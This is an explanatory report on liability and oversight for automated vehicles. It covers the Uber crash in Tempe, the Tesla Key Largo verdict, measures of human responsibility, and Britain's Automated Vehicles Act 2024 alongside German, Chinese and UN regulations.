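### The last six seconds in Tempe

Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at about 10 p.m., away from any crosswalk, when the Uber vehicle approached at about 44 mph. The NTSB used the vehicle's data and cameras to reconstruct what followed.

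| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The system reclassifies her as an unknown object and expects her to stay where she is |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, and then expects her to continue along the next lane |
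| 1.5 | It classifies her as unknown again, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, can no longer steer around her, and holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel, which disengages the system |
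| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system detected Herzberg early but could not predict her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

Uber built in the one-second delay to avoid violent braking for hazards that did not exist. Whenever a situation called for braking harder than 7 m/s², the system waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The design therefore relied on the operator most in emergencies, when she had little time to act, and it did not alert her when the delay began. If the system's maximum permitted braking could still prevent a collision after the second had passed, it would brake. Otherwise it would sound an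 alert and slow gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own emergency braking switched on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

### Findings and criminal cases

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds, and glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators she had been using the tablet on which operators recorded events, but the tablet's data did not match her account.

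An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. The investigators allowed for the curve before the crash site, where drivers tend not to look far beyond their lane, and estimated that she would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. In their tests, the car could stop from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds.

They also found that Uber had made inattention more likely and harder to catch. Until the autumn of 2017 its test cars carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events. Uber then gave both jobs to the person at the wheel. It filmed its operators but seldom checked the recordings, though it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018 and dismissed nine. There was no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings, although she had completed the route 73 times. Uber's self-driving division had no safety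 department or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB listed the division's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to guard against complacency as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by methamphetamine and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The operator could not have made any of these changes, but Uber could have made most of them before the crash.

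Prosecutors announced in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Ryan and colleagues recount that the operator eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. She received three years' supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family out of court, which Ryan and colleagues regard as a missed opportunity to test who is civilly liable when such a system contributes to a death. The NTSB's findings could not have resolved that question, because the agency does not assign legal fault and federal law keeps its reports out of evidence in civil suits for damages.

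### Key Largo and the verdict against Tesla

A jury did consider the maker's responsibility in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot engaged when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

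The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it had not designed the system for, did too little to keep them attentive, and advertised it in a way that encouraged too much trust. They did not claim that McGee had driven carefully. McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. He was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control, and he had taken his eyes off the road. According to Tesla, no car of the time could have prevented the crash.

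In August 2025 the federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which pay for the victims' losses, came to about $43 million, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). That share implies a total of about

$43 million ÷ 0.33 = $130 million.

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish misconduct, against Tesla alone:

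$43 million + $200 million = $243 million.

McGee therefore bore two-thirds of the responsibility for the crash, but more than four-fifths of Tesla's bill was punishment for the company's own conduct.

The trial court let the award stand, and Tesla appealed. In July 2026, while the appeal was pending, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. They asked the federal appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, a cap in Florida law that they said the trial court had failed to apply. They also argued that excessive punishment discourages useful innovation. The cap's effect depends on which compensatory figure the court multiplies. Three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages is about $129 million, which would reduce the total Tesla owes to about $172 million. Three times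 the full $130 million is $390 million, far more than the jury awarded, so the cap would change nothing.

快科技 also reports that a Florida Senate bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems, including by restricting when courts could award punitive damages against them, stalled in committee in March 2026. If such a bill passed, makers would face less risk from jury verdicts, and no prior approval requirement would replace that check.

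### Crumple zone or fair blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The term describes a human operator who has little control over an automated system but absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Ryan and colleagues, who prefer the term "liability sink", add that the operator may not adequately understand the system's outputs.

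Tempe fits this description. The operator was the only person convicted, though she had not written the software, disabled the Volvo's brakes or decided that one person should do two jobs. She also had to monitor automation, and the NTSB cites research in settings from air traffic control to industrial plants showing that people do this poorly and miss more failures when failures are rare. An operator who has completed a route 73 times without a serious problem has learned that looking away is usually safe. As the software improves, she has even less reason to expect a failure.

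The opposing view is that a person who accepts a duty to supervise should answer for neglecting it. The Tempe operator had three weeks of training and knew that Uber banned phones at the wheel. Her job was to prevent this kind of collision, and she had time to do it. Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and listed her phone use among the reasons, along with failings by Uber and NHTSA. If supervisors could always plead that monitoring is difficult, nobody could rely on them. McGee had even less excuse, because he chose to use Autopilot and no employer set his working conditions.

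This second view seems right about the operator's conduct. She had more control in those last seconds than a person in a true crumple zone. The MAX pilots had to counter a function that nobody had told them about, while she knew her task and could have done it by looking up. But her guilt does not excuse Uber, which still had a duty to plan for inattentive operators. It had already caught 18 of them using their phones, so it had good reason to expect that some would stop watching. The Miami jury reasoned in a similar way when it held the driver mostly responsible and still punished the manufacturer.

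Whether a supervisor can fulfil their duty also depends on the period considered. Watching the road for four seconds is easy, but staying alert through every shift for months, with almost nothing to do, is much harder. Uber's operators also had to look away from the road to record events on the tablet, which conflicted with their duty to watch it. An approval authority would need evidence about the whole shift before it accepted a human supervisor as a safeguard. Britain has since taken a different approach to cars it authorises as self-driving, giving the person in the driving seat legal immunity for how the car drives.

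### Mapping the duties at Tempe

Ryan and colleagues offer a method for listing such duties before an accident and checking them afterwards. Each entry has the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O". The actor may be a person, an institution or an AI system, and the occurrence may be a decision, an action or an omission. An asterisk marks an occurrence that belongs to an AI system.

Analysts first list the actors, their tasks and the resources they use, such as a collision warning, and connect them in a diagram. They then check each task against guidewords that describe how it could fail, including "insufficient", "late", "missing", "misassigned" and "overloaded". After an accident, they also record which senses of responsibility apply. The table summarizes the paper's findings on Tempe.

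| Actor A | is responsible for occurrence O | What went wrong | Responsibility after the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Monitoring for potential collisions | Insufficient | Moral |
| Operator | Intervening to prevent a collision | Late | Moral; guilty plea to endangerment |
| Automated driving system | Warning of a collision* | Late | Causal only |
| Uber | Monitoring the operator's attention | Insufficient | Causal; liability untested |
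| Uber | Analysing the risks of an experimental system | Insufficient | Causal; liability untested |
| Uber | Ensuring a culture in which staff can raise safety concerns | Insufficient | Moral; liability untested |
| Regulators | Overseeing automated vehicles | Missing | Causal; no liability |

The map shows how one actor's failure adds to another's burden. Uber's weak risk analysis led to a system that warned too late, so the operator had more to do in less time. If Uber had drawn the map beforehand, the guideword "overloaded" might have prompted someone to question the decision to remove the second person.

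The method is weaker at deciding how much each failure matters, and the paper acknowledges that such judgements may be highly subjective. For example, the paper assigns Uber only causal responsibility for its poor risk analysis, because its staff worked under heavy pressure to deliver and felt discouraged from raising safety concerns. This may excuse an individual engineer, but it is a poor excuse for Uber as an institution, which was responsible for those conditions. The public record was not detailed enough to divide the company into the people who made each decision, so the diagram shows Uber, its most powerful actor, in the least detail.

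### Measuring a supervisor's influence

A map of duties shows what a supervisor is supposed to do, but not how much difference she makes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of human causal responsibility based on information theory. It starts from entropy, written H, which expresses in bits how uncertain an outcome is:

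H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The measure is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z).

Z is the final action. The Y terms are the machine's part: the data it collects (Y₁ to Yₘ), its analysis (Yₐ) and the action it selects (Yₛ). The vertical bar means "once these are known", so the ratio is the share of uncertainty about the final action that remains when all the Y terms are known. In the model, only the human can account for that remainder. The score ranges from 0, when the machine determines the final action, to 1, when the final action is independent of the machine.

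If the machine only makes a recommendation, Y, and the human always makes the final choice, X, the formula reduces to

Resp(Z) = H(X | Y) / H(X).

Suppose a delivery robot asks a remote supervisor for permission at 1,000 road crossings. It recommends "go" at 500 of them and "wait" at the other 500. The supervisor follows its advice 99% of the time, overruling five recommendations of each kind. Her final choices are then also 500 "go" and 500 "wait", so

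H(X) = 1 bit.

Once the robot's recommendation is known, there is only a 1% chance that she will do something else:

H(X | Y) = −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 = 0.0144 + 0.0664 = 0.0808 bits.

Her causal responsibility is

0.0808 / 1 = 0.081, or about 8%.

She made the final decision at every crossing, but the robot's advice accounts for about 92% of the uncertainty about what happened. If she overruled it 10% of the time, her score would rise to about 47%.

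Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simulated weapon system in which a human has the final say on every target. They assumed that the human is rational and wants the same outcomes as the system's designers. When the machine was more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects, human responsibility fell below 20%. The score was the same whether the human had to approve each attack or could only stop it. They conclude that keeping a human "in the loop" can be misleading, because the person may still have the duty but no longer have any influence.

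The measure omits much that a regulator would want to know. It records how much influence a supervisor has, regardless of the quality of her decisions. A supervisor who ignored the robot and tossed a coin at every crossing would score 100%, while one who always did the opposite of what it advised would score 0%, because its advice would still predict her choice perfectly. A careful supervisor who checks every recommendation and finds nearly all of them correct gets the same low score as one who approves them unread. The formula also ignores the stakes, so ten corrections in 1,000 may look trivial even if they prevented a death.

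The formula also leaves out time pressure and assumes that the person and the machine behave consistently over the period measured. At Tempe, the supervisor's attention lapsed when there were only seconds to react. Because the formula includes only a human user and a machine, Uber's design choices count as part of the machine.

Entropy describes a pattern over many events, which makes it hard to apply to a single crash. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds two measures for single events. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person's own observations and how much from the machine. The other rates how reasonable the person's action was, given the information they had and how serious each possible mistake would be. In the paper's example, a warning system indicates a 72% chance of danger, but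 the user's own observation puts it at 1%. Combining the two gives about 8%. The user ignores the warning and turns out to be wrong, but the decision still scores as fully reasonable.

This protects people from hindsight, but it could also excuse the operator at Tempe. Until the last second, she had no sign of Herzberg, because the system had given no alert and her eyes were on the console. Judged only on the information she had, she could seem reasonable in leaving the car to drive itself. To find fault with her, an investigator would have to consider what she would have seen if she had been watching the road, as her duty required. The formula does not include that duty.

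## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act: a company that answers for the driving

At Tempe and Key Largo, the person behind the wheel remained responsible for the driving even while software steered. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* changes this for vehicles the government authorises as self-driving. A named company becomes responsible for how such a vehicle drives, and the person inside has immunity from prosecution for its driving while the system is engaged. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, after a four-year review by the law reform commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland. The main scheme is not yet operating, and the government plans to complete the regulations it needs in 2027.

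### The self-driving test

Under section 1, a vehicle satisfies the self-driving test if it is designed or adapted to travel autonomously using one of its features, and can do so safely and legally with that feature. The Act defines these terms as follows:

- A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately.
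- It travels safely if it meets an "acceptably safe standard". The transport secretary must judge this with particular regard to a published statement of safety principles.
- It travels legally if the risk that it will commit a traffic infraction is acceptably low.

A traffic infraction is anything the vehicle does while the feature is engaged that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if a person were in control. Regulators must assume that nobody could prove anything about this imaginary driver's state of mind, so running a red light is an infraction regardless of why the software did it.

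The British definition of autonomous travel excludes what Uber and Tesla were doing. A vehicle fails the test if it is safe only because someone is watching the road, though the authority can accept one that relies on a person to take over after a timed request.

Authorisation is separate from type approval, which a vehicle also needs. The Department for Transport's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (December 2025), assigns both jobs to the Vehicle Certification Agency. Type approval covers the vehicle's technical and environmental standards, while authorisation changes who is legally responsible for its behaviour.

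For each self-driving feature, the authorisation must specify whether it needs a person in the vehicle, how someone engages and disengages it, and the locations and circumstances in which it passes the test, which amount to a legally binding operational design domain. One car might have a motorway feature that needs someone in the driving seat and a parking feature that does not. The method of engagement matters because criminal responsibility transfers when the feature is engaged. If a car has several features, it must be possible to establish which one, if any, was engaged at any time.

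### The company and the operator

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times, and a public register must record the entity's name. The entity could be the carmaker or the developer of the driving software. It has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to satisfy the self-driving test after approval, including when an update changes the car's behaviour or when the roads around it change but its software stays the same.

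The company must be of good repute, in good financial standing and competent to carry out its duties. The Department for Transport suggests how officials might check each requirement. A company with unspent convictions for serious or relevant offences would fail the test of repute. It would need enough money to keep updating the software throughout the vehicle's life, respond to regulators, and pay any penalties or redress. It might show this with a bank balance, an overdraft facility or insurance. To prove competence, it might submit a documented safety management system that names individual roles and the skills each requires, which Uber's self-driving division would have struggled to do in 2018.

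A licensed "no-user-in-charge operator" must oversee any journey with nobody in a position to drive, including those with nobody on board. The operator has to detect and respond to problems, such as a breakdown or a passenger who falls ill, and must meet the same tests of repute, finance and competence. One firm may be both the self-driving entity and the operator. Using a vehicle with nobody in a position to control it will be an offence unless an authorised feature is engaged and a licensed operator is overseeing the journey. The maximum sentence for this offence is life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone.

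The operator's staff may include remote assistants, who might identify an object for the software or suggest a path around an obstruction. The Department for Transport proposes that this help should not be safety-critical and the driving system should keep final responsibility for how the vehicle drives. This would prevent an operator from relying on remote assistants to stop the vehicle in an emergency. But the department has not decided how many vehicles one assistant may support, and an overloaded assistant could miss a problem that the operator has a duty to detect.

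### What the user-in-charge answers for

If a feature needs a person in the vehicle, that person is the driver until the feature is engaged and then becomes the "user-in-charge". Under the Act's second part, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives while the feature is engaged. The immunity also covers offences that result from something the vehicle did before the person took over, unless the person then drove below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

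There are four exceptions.

1. The vehicle has properly issued a transition demand and the transition period has ended.
2. The offence concerns where the vehicle has parked or stopped, and the user-in-charge has voluntarily left it there.
3. The vehicle has entered or stayed on a road without someone paying the required toll or charge.
4. The feature is engaged outside its authorised locations and circumstances because the user-in-charge deliberately interfered with the vehicle's equipment, or knew that someone else had.

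The law otherwise still treats the user-in-charge as the driver. They need a valid licence, must stay within the limits for alcohol and drugs, and must remain awake in the driving seat. They commit an offence if they engage the feature when any competent and careful user would see that the vehicle's condition makes it dangerous. They do not have to watch the road. The Department for Transport expects them to be able to watch a film on the car's built-in screen, which would switch off when the car issued a transition demand. Using a handheld phone remains illegal.

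### One motorway journey

Suppose a woman owns a car with a feature authorised for motorways in good weather, and its transition period is 10 seconds. The Act does not set this figure. It comes from UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping, which requires at least that long. At 70 mph, or about 31.3 metres per second, the car would cover

31.3 × 10 = 313 metres

before her time ran out.

| Time | Event | Who answers for the driving |
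|---|---|---|
| Before 17:00:00 | She drives onto the motorway | She does, as the driver |
| 17:00:00 | She engages the feature and starts a film | The company |
| 17:20:00 | The car breaks a temporary speed limit | The company, which may face sanctions; she is immune |
| 17:40:00 | Heavy rain lies ahead, and the car demands that she take over | The company |
| 17:40:00 to 17:40:10 | The car must keep driving safely and legally while she prepares | The company, unless she takes control earlier and becomes the driver |
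| 17:40:10 | She has not responded, and the car signals that the period has ended | She does, although she is not controlling the car |
| After 17:40:10 | The car must deal safely with her failure to respond, for example by stopping | She does, unless an offence results from the car's failure to do this |

If she takes the wheel at 17:40:06, she is the driver from then on. But if the car hands over control so close behind a stationary lorry that no careful driver could avoid hitting it, she keeps her immunity for the collision because it results from what the car did earlier. She loses that immunity if she had time to brake and did not.

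The outcome also changes if she has altered the car's software so that the motorway feature works on country lanes. If she engages it on a lane and the car hits a cyclist, she is responsible as if she had been driving, even if the car issued no transition demand. This exception applies only if she both interfered with the car and used the feature where it is not authorised. If a software error lets the feature engage on the lane, she stays immune because she did not interfere with the car. If she has tampered with the car but uses the feature only where it is authorised, this exception does not remove her immunity, although she may have committed other offences. She also keeps her immunity if a stranger tampered with the car without her knowledge. In England and Wales, the stranger could face up to 14 years in prison if the interference leads to death or serious injury.

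The change at 17:40:10 is the most contestable part of this arrangement, because it makes a person who may be confused or ill answerable for a car that is still driving itself. Her duty is still much easier than the one Uber gave its operator. She does not have to detect the hazard, and the regulations must ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that anyone who might legally be in her seat, including people with disabilities, can perceive the demand. The car must also cope if she does nothing.

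Whether the duty is achievable depends on the length of the transition period. The Act sets a goal-based rule that the period must be long enough for the person to prepare to take control and then take it. The Department for Transport has asked whether the Act should also specify a minimum number of seconds, and what evidence exists that people can safely resume driving after doing something else. Adopting 10 seconds mainly because other countries use it would repeat the FAA's error with the pilots' four-second response. Someone who looks up from a film may take the wheel well before understanding the surrounding traffic.

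Proving when control changed hands could also be difficult. To claim immunity in a criminal case, the user-in-charge must prove that she was in that role at the time and that the transition period had not ended. If she instead argues that the car failed to deal safely with her lack of response, she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove her claim beyond reasonable doubt. In both cases the best evidence will probably be the vehicle's data, which the company may control.

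### Who pays after a crash

An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation for victims, regardless of any immunity from prosecution. It makes the insurer of a self-driving vehicle directly liable when the vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the insurer can reduce the payment if the claimant contributed to the accident, and can recover its money from whoever was responsible. These provisions came into force in April 2021.

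A cyclist injured at 17:20:00 would therefore not have to prove a defect in the software. The insurer would pay the cyclist, then claim against the manufacturer if it thought it could win. This addresses the liability gap that Burton and colleagues identified.

Ordinary compulsory motor insurance does not cover a driver's own injuries, but under the 2018 Act the woman in the driving seat can also claim if the car was driving itself. Her compensation could therefore depend on whether the system was still engaged a second before impact. The insurer might also argue that she contributed to the accident, for instance by failing to install an update. The Department for Transport is considering a requirement to keep the relevant data for 39 months, which covers the three years a person normally has to bring an injury claim, plus three months to retrieve the records.

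### Sanctions against companies

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government sanction a self-driving entity whose vehicle commits a traffic infraction. A compliance notice can require the company to make changes that reduce the chance of a repeat. A redress notice can require it to make up for loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance to road users, so a robotaxi that blocks a junction for an hour could cost its company money even if it injures nobody. The government can also impose a fine, and regulations may link the maximum to the company's turnover. These three sanctions do not apply to the self-driving entity if a licensed operator's breach of its own duties wholly caused the infraction.

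The government can also vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation without the company's consent after a single infraction. It can suspend an authorisation on suspicion while it investigates. The Department for Transport intends to act in proportion to the harm and the future risk, so one case of speeding would be unlikely to take a whole fleet off the road.

The Act's criminal offences for companies concern what they disclose about safety. A company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading safety information or withholds information it has a duty to provide. It has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions. A senior manager who consented to the company's offence is also guilty of it, and an individual convicted of it can receive up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular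 kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone.

The Boeing case shows why disclosure deserves this emphasis, since the FAA apparently never received the company's record of a pilot's ten-second response. In Britain, a similar omission would be an offence only if a regulation or notice required the information. Officials will therefore have to write those requirements broadly enough to cover results they do not know about.

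Regulations may also require a company to nominate an individual who is responsible for its safety information. If the company commits a disclosure offence, that individual is also guilty unless they prove they took all reasonable precautions to prevent it. A company could create a new internal liability sink by nominating a junior employee with little access to engineers. The Act requires the individual's consent, and the department expects companies to nominate someone senior.

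None of these offences punishes the driving itself. If a company discloses everything required and its car still kills a pedestrian through a mistake that would make a human driver guilty of careless driving, there may be nobody to convict. The company could still be prosecuted for corporate manslaughter, but that requires a gross failure in how it managed its activities. Britain has accepted this in exchange for a company that has to correct the fault across its whole fleet, which convicting one driver could not achieve. Independent inspectors will also investigate crashes to find their causes without assigning blame, as other inspectors already do for aircraft, trains and ships.

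### When software changes

The Act makes the self-driving entity responsible for a vehicle after an update, but it does not settle which updates need new approval. The Department for Transport asked that question in its call for evidence, which closed on 5 March 2026. It noted that companies will want to make existing features work in more places, add new features and change software in response to experience on the road.

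Some of these changes are harder to deal with than others. A company that wants its motorway feature to work on city streets needs at least a variation of its authorisation, because the authorisation specifies the locations. An update that changes how the car judges gaps in traffic doesn't change the locations, but it could affect safety more. The Act gives some guidance on such updates by requiring an authorisation for a type of vehicle to describe the type so that the government's assessment applies equally to every vehicle covered. If half a fleet runs new software that brakes differently, an assessment of the old version may no longer apply to the whole fleet.

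Reapproving every update would delay urgent repairs, including security fixes, but letting the company decide which updates need reapproval would allow it to classify a large change as a small one, as Boeing did with MCAS. By late July 2026 the government had not responded to the evidence it received, according to a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

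### The "careful and competent" standard

The government cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles. The Act requires these principles to be designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that road safety improves overall. The UK government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (June 2026) proposed ten principles and set the standard at the same level of safety as such drivers, the lowest the Act allows.

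The draft principles are goal-based. Self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code;
2. maintain control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to road and weather conditions;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for all, without disproportionately increasing the risk to any group;
7. interact safely with other road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision;
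8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. drive themselves only within their design limits;
10. take account of the territory where they operate.

The government mainly argues that "careful and competent" is already a higher standard than average, since the average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted. The phrase also matches the wording of the UN's new regulation on automated driving, so companies would not have to meet a separate British standard. A stricter standard might delay vehicles that would save lives, and the industry objected that nobody had defined or could measure one.

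Critics replied that the standard is unambitious for machines that never drink or tire. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher standard and others because they doubted that vehicles could meet it. Participants in public workshops were more willing to accept the standard once they understood that it was higher than average, but they often found its wording ambiguous. Research by the consultancy DG Cities found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from the transport technology association ITS UK, supported the draft as a sensible foundation.

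The evidence that self-driving vehicles can be safer than human drivers comes mostly from the United States. The UK government cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo, whose vehicles had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles without anyone at the wheel. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) questions whether such results would carry over to London's complex roads. The committee also heard doubts about operators' safety claims from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there. The tenth draft principle partly addresses the committee's concern by requiring comparisons with human drivers to use comparable places and unimpaired British drivers.

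Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government rejected this because early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. A rough calculation supports its point. Britain has about five road deaths for every billion vehicle miles. A fleet exactly as safe as the average would expect three deaths in

3 ÷ 5 × 1 billion = 600 million miles,

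and would have about a 5% chance of getting that far with none. A fleet would therefore need about 600 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than average. A hundred cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would take 120 years. Injuries are more common, so a test based on them would need fewer miles, but still more than a small trial could provide.

The government proposes to assess behaviour instead, using competencies adapted from the human driving test. It expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as those drivers. This inference is weaker for software than for people. An examiner who sees a learner stop for one pedestrian can reasonably expect her to stop for the next, but Uber's system discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, a mistake no human driver would make. The government acknowledges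 that self-driving vehicles may bring different risks, and it must publish an annual report on how authorised vehicles perform.

The draft also leaves out how a vehicle hands control back to the user-in-charge. The UK government says the principles concern whether the vehicle can drive itself, and that other regulations will cover the handover. This follows the wording of the self-driving test, but a car could satisfy all ten principles and still hand over control badly. Until the government writes those regulations, nobody can say exactly when criminal responsibility will return to the user-in-charge.

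### What is in force in December 2026

Only parts of the scheme are in force so far. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* records that since January 2026 the existing offences of tampering with a vehicle and fitting unsuitable parts have covered software. The provisions on permits for automated passenger services took effect in May, but the Act's civil penalties for breaking permit rules did not. From January 2027, companies may not market a vehicle to the public as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" unless the government has listed or authorised it as such. Tesla's advertising was one of the complaints in the Key Largo case.

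| Provision | Start |
|---|---|
| Insurers directly liable for accidents caused by self-driving vehicles | April 2021 |
| Software covered by the tampering and unsuitable-parts offences | 1 January 2026 |
| Permits for automated passenger services | 15 May 2026 |
| Restrictions on marketing terms | 7 January 2027 |
| Vehicle authorisation, self-driving entities, operator licences and the user-in-charge's immunity | Planned for 2027 |

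The consultation on the safety principles closed on 9 September 2026. The government said in its earlier *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* that it aimed to have the remaining regulations ready by the second half of 2027.

The permits allow companies to run pilot services without a driver before the full scheme begins. London's first commercial service did not use a permit. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September 2026 in cars licensed as private hire vehicles. Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that a licensed driver must sit at the wheel, ready to intervene, and stays legally responsible throughout the journey. At that time, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process. The rides were still supervised on 1 November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks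 More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

London's passengers therefore ride under much the same division of responsibility as applied to Uber's test car in Tempe. The company faces less regulatory risk than it would as an authorised self-driving entity, and the driver faces more.

### Germany and China

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in operating areas that the authorities approve. The amended Act gives specific duties to a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely switch off the vehicle's driving system and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the vehicle can pass only by crossing a solid line, it stops, proposes the manoeuvre and waits for the supervisor to assess it and decide whether to approve it. The supervisor must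 also deactivate the system when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, respond to warnings about the vehicle's technical condition, and contact the passengers if it has brought itself to a safe stop.

In Germany, the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must maintain it and ensure that someone carries out the supervisor's duties. The keeper is also liable, without proof of fault, for injuries the vehicle causes, and must have insurance that covers the supervisor's liability. Britain plans to give the corresponding duties to the licensed operator and let it organise its staff. The German approach makes clear who must approve a risky manoeuvre, but that person may be blamed if the vehicle gives them poor information.

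Under China's draft Road Traffic Safety Law of August 2026, if a car breaks a traffic rule while its automated driving system is engaged, the manufacturer or importer would have to deal with the violation. In Britain, the same event would be an infraction, and the self-driving entity, which need not be the manufacturer, could face a notice or fine.

The Chinese proposal on violations leaves compensation for crash victims to Article 76 of the existing law, as amended in 2021. The vehicle's compulsory insurer pays first, up to a limit. If the victim is a pedestrian who was not at fault, the motor vehicle's side pays the rest. A manufacturer could therefore have to deal with a red-light violation while the car's insurer and owner paid the person the car hit.

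## UN rules for automated driving: from fixed limits to safety cases

Britain and Germany decide for themselves who answers for a self-driving car, but many of their technical requirements for cars come from a United Nations body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations. The first of its two regulations on automated driving, Regulation 157 from 2020, covers cars that keep to their lane on a motorway, and it fixes speeds, distances and times. Regulation 185, adopted in June 2026, covers automated driving systems in general and leaves most of the numbers to the manufacturer, who must justify them in a safety case. This changes who answers for the numbers. If ten seconds proves too short for a person to take over the driving, the fault under Regulation 157 lies partly with the people who wrote the rule, whereas under Regulation 185 it lies with the manufacturer who chose the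 figure, and perhaps with the official who accepted it.

### The numbers in Regulation 157

Regulation 157 entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. It applies to automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without driver input. Drivers can switch these systems on only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original text also limited the systems to 60 km/h, which made them useful mainly in traffic jams. In June 2022 the forum raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes, according to *UN R157* (2022), an entry on the vehicle regulation website GlobalAutoRegs.

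The amended text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows higher speeds only to more capable cars. To exceed 60 km/h, a car must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safe stopping place. It must also see further ahead: at least 46 metres for a top speed of 60 km/h, and 150 metres for 130 km/h. These distances assume braking at 5 m/s². At 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, a car braking at that rate needs

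36.1² ÷ (2 × 5) = 130 metres

to stop. The remaining 20 metres give the system about half a second to recognise an obstacle and start braking.

The regulation also specifies which collisions the car must avoid.

| Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A stationary vehicle or a blocked lane | Stop in time, at any speed at which the system operates |
| The vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can | Avoid a collision, unless that vehicle had just cut in too close |
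| A pedestrian in plain view crosses at up to 5 km/h | Avoid a collision at up to 60 km/h; at higher speeds, try to reduce the chance of one |
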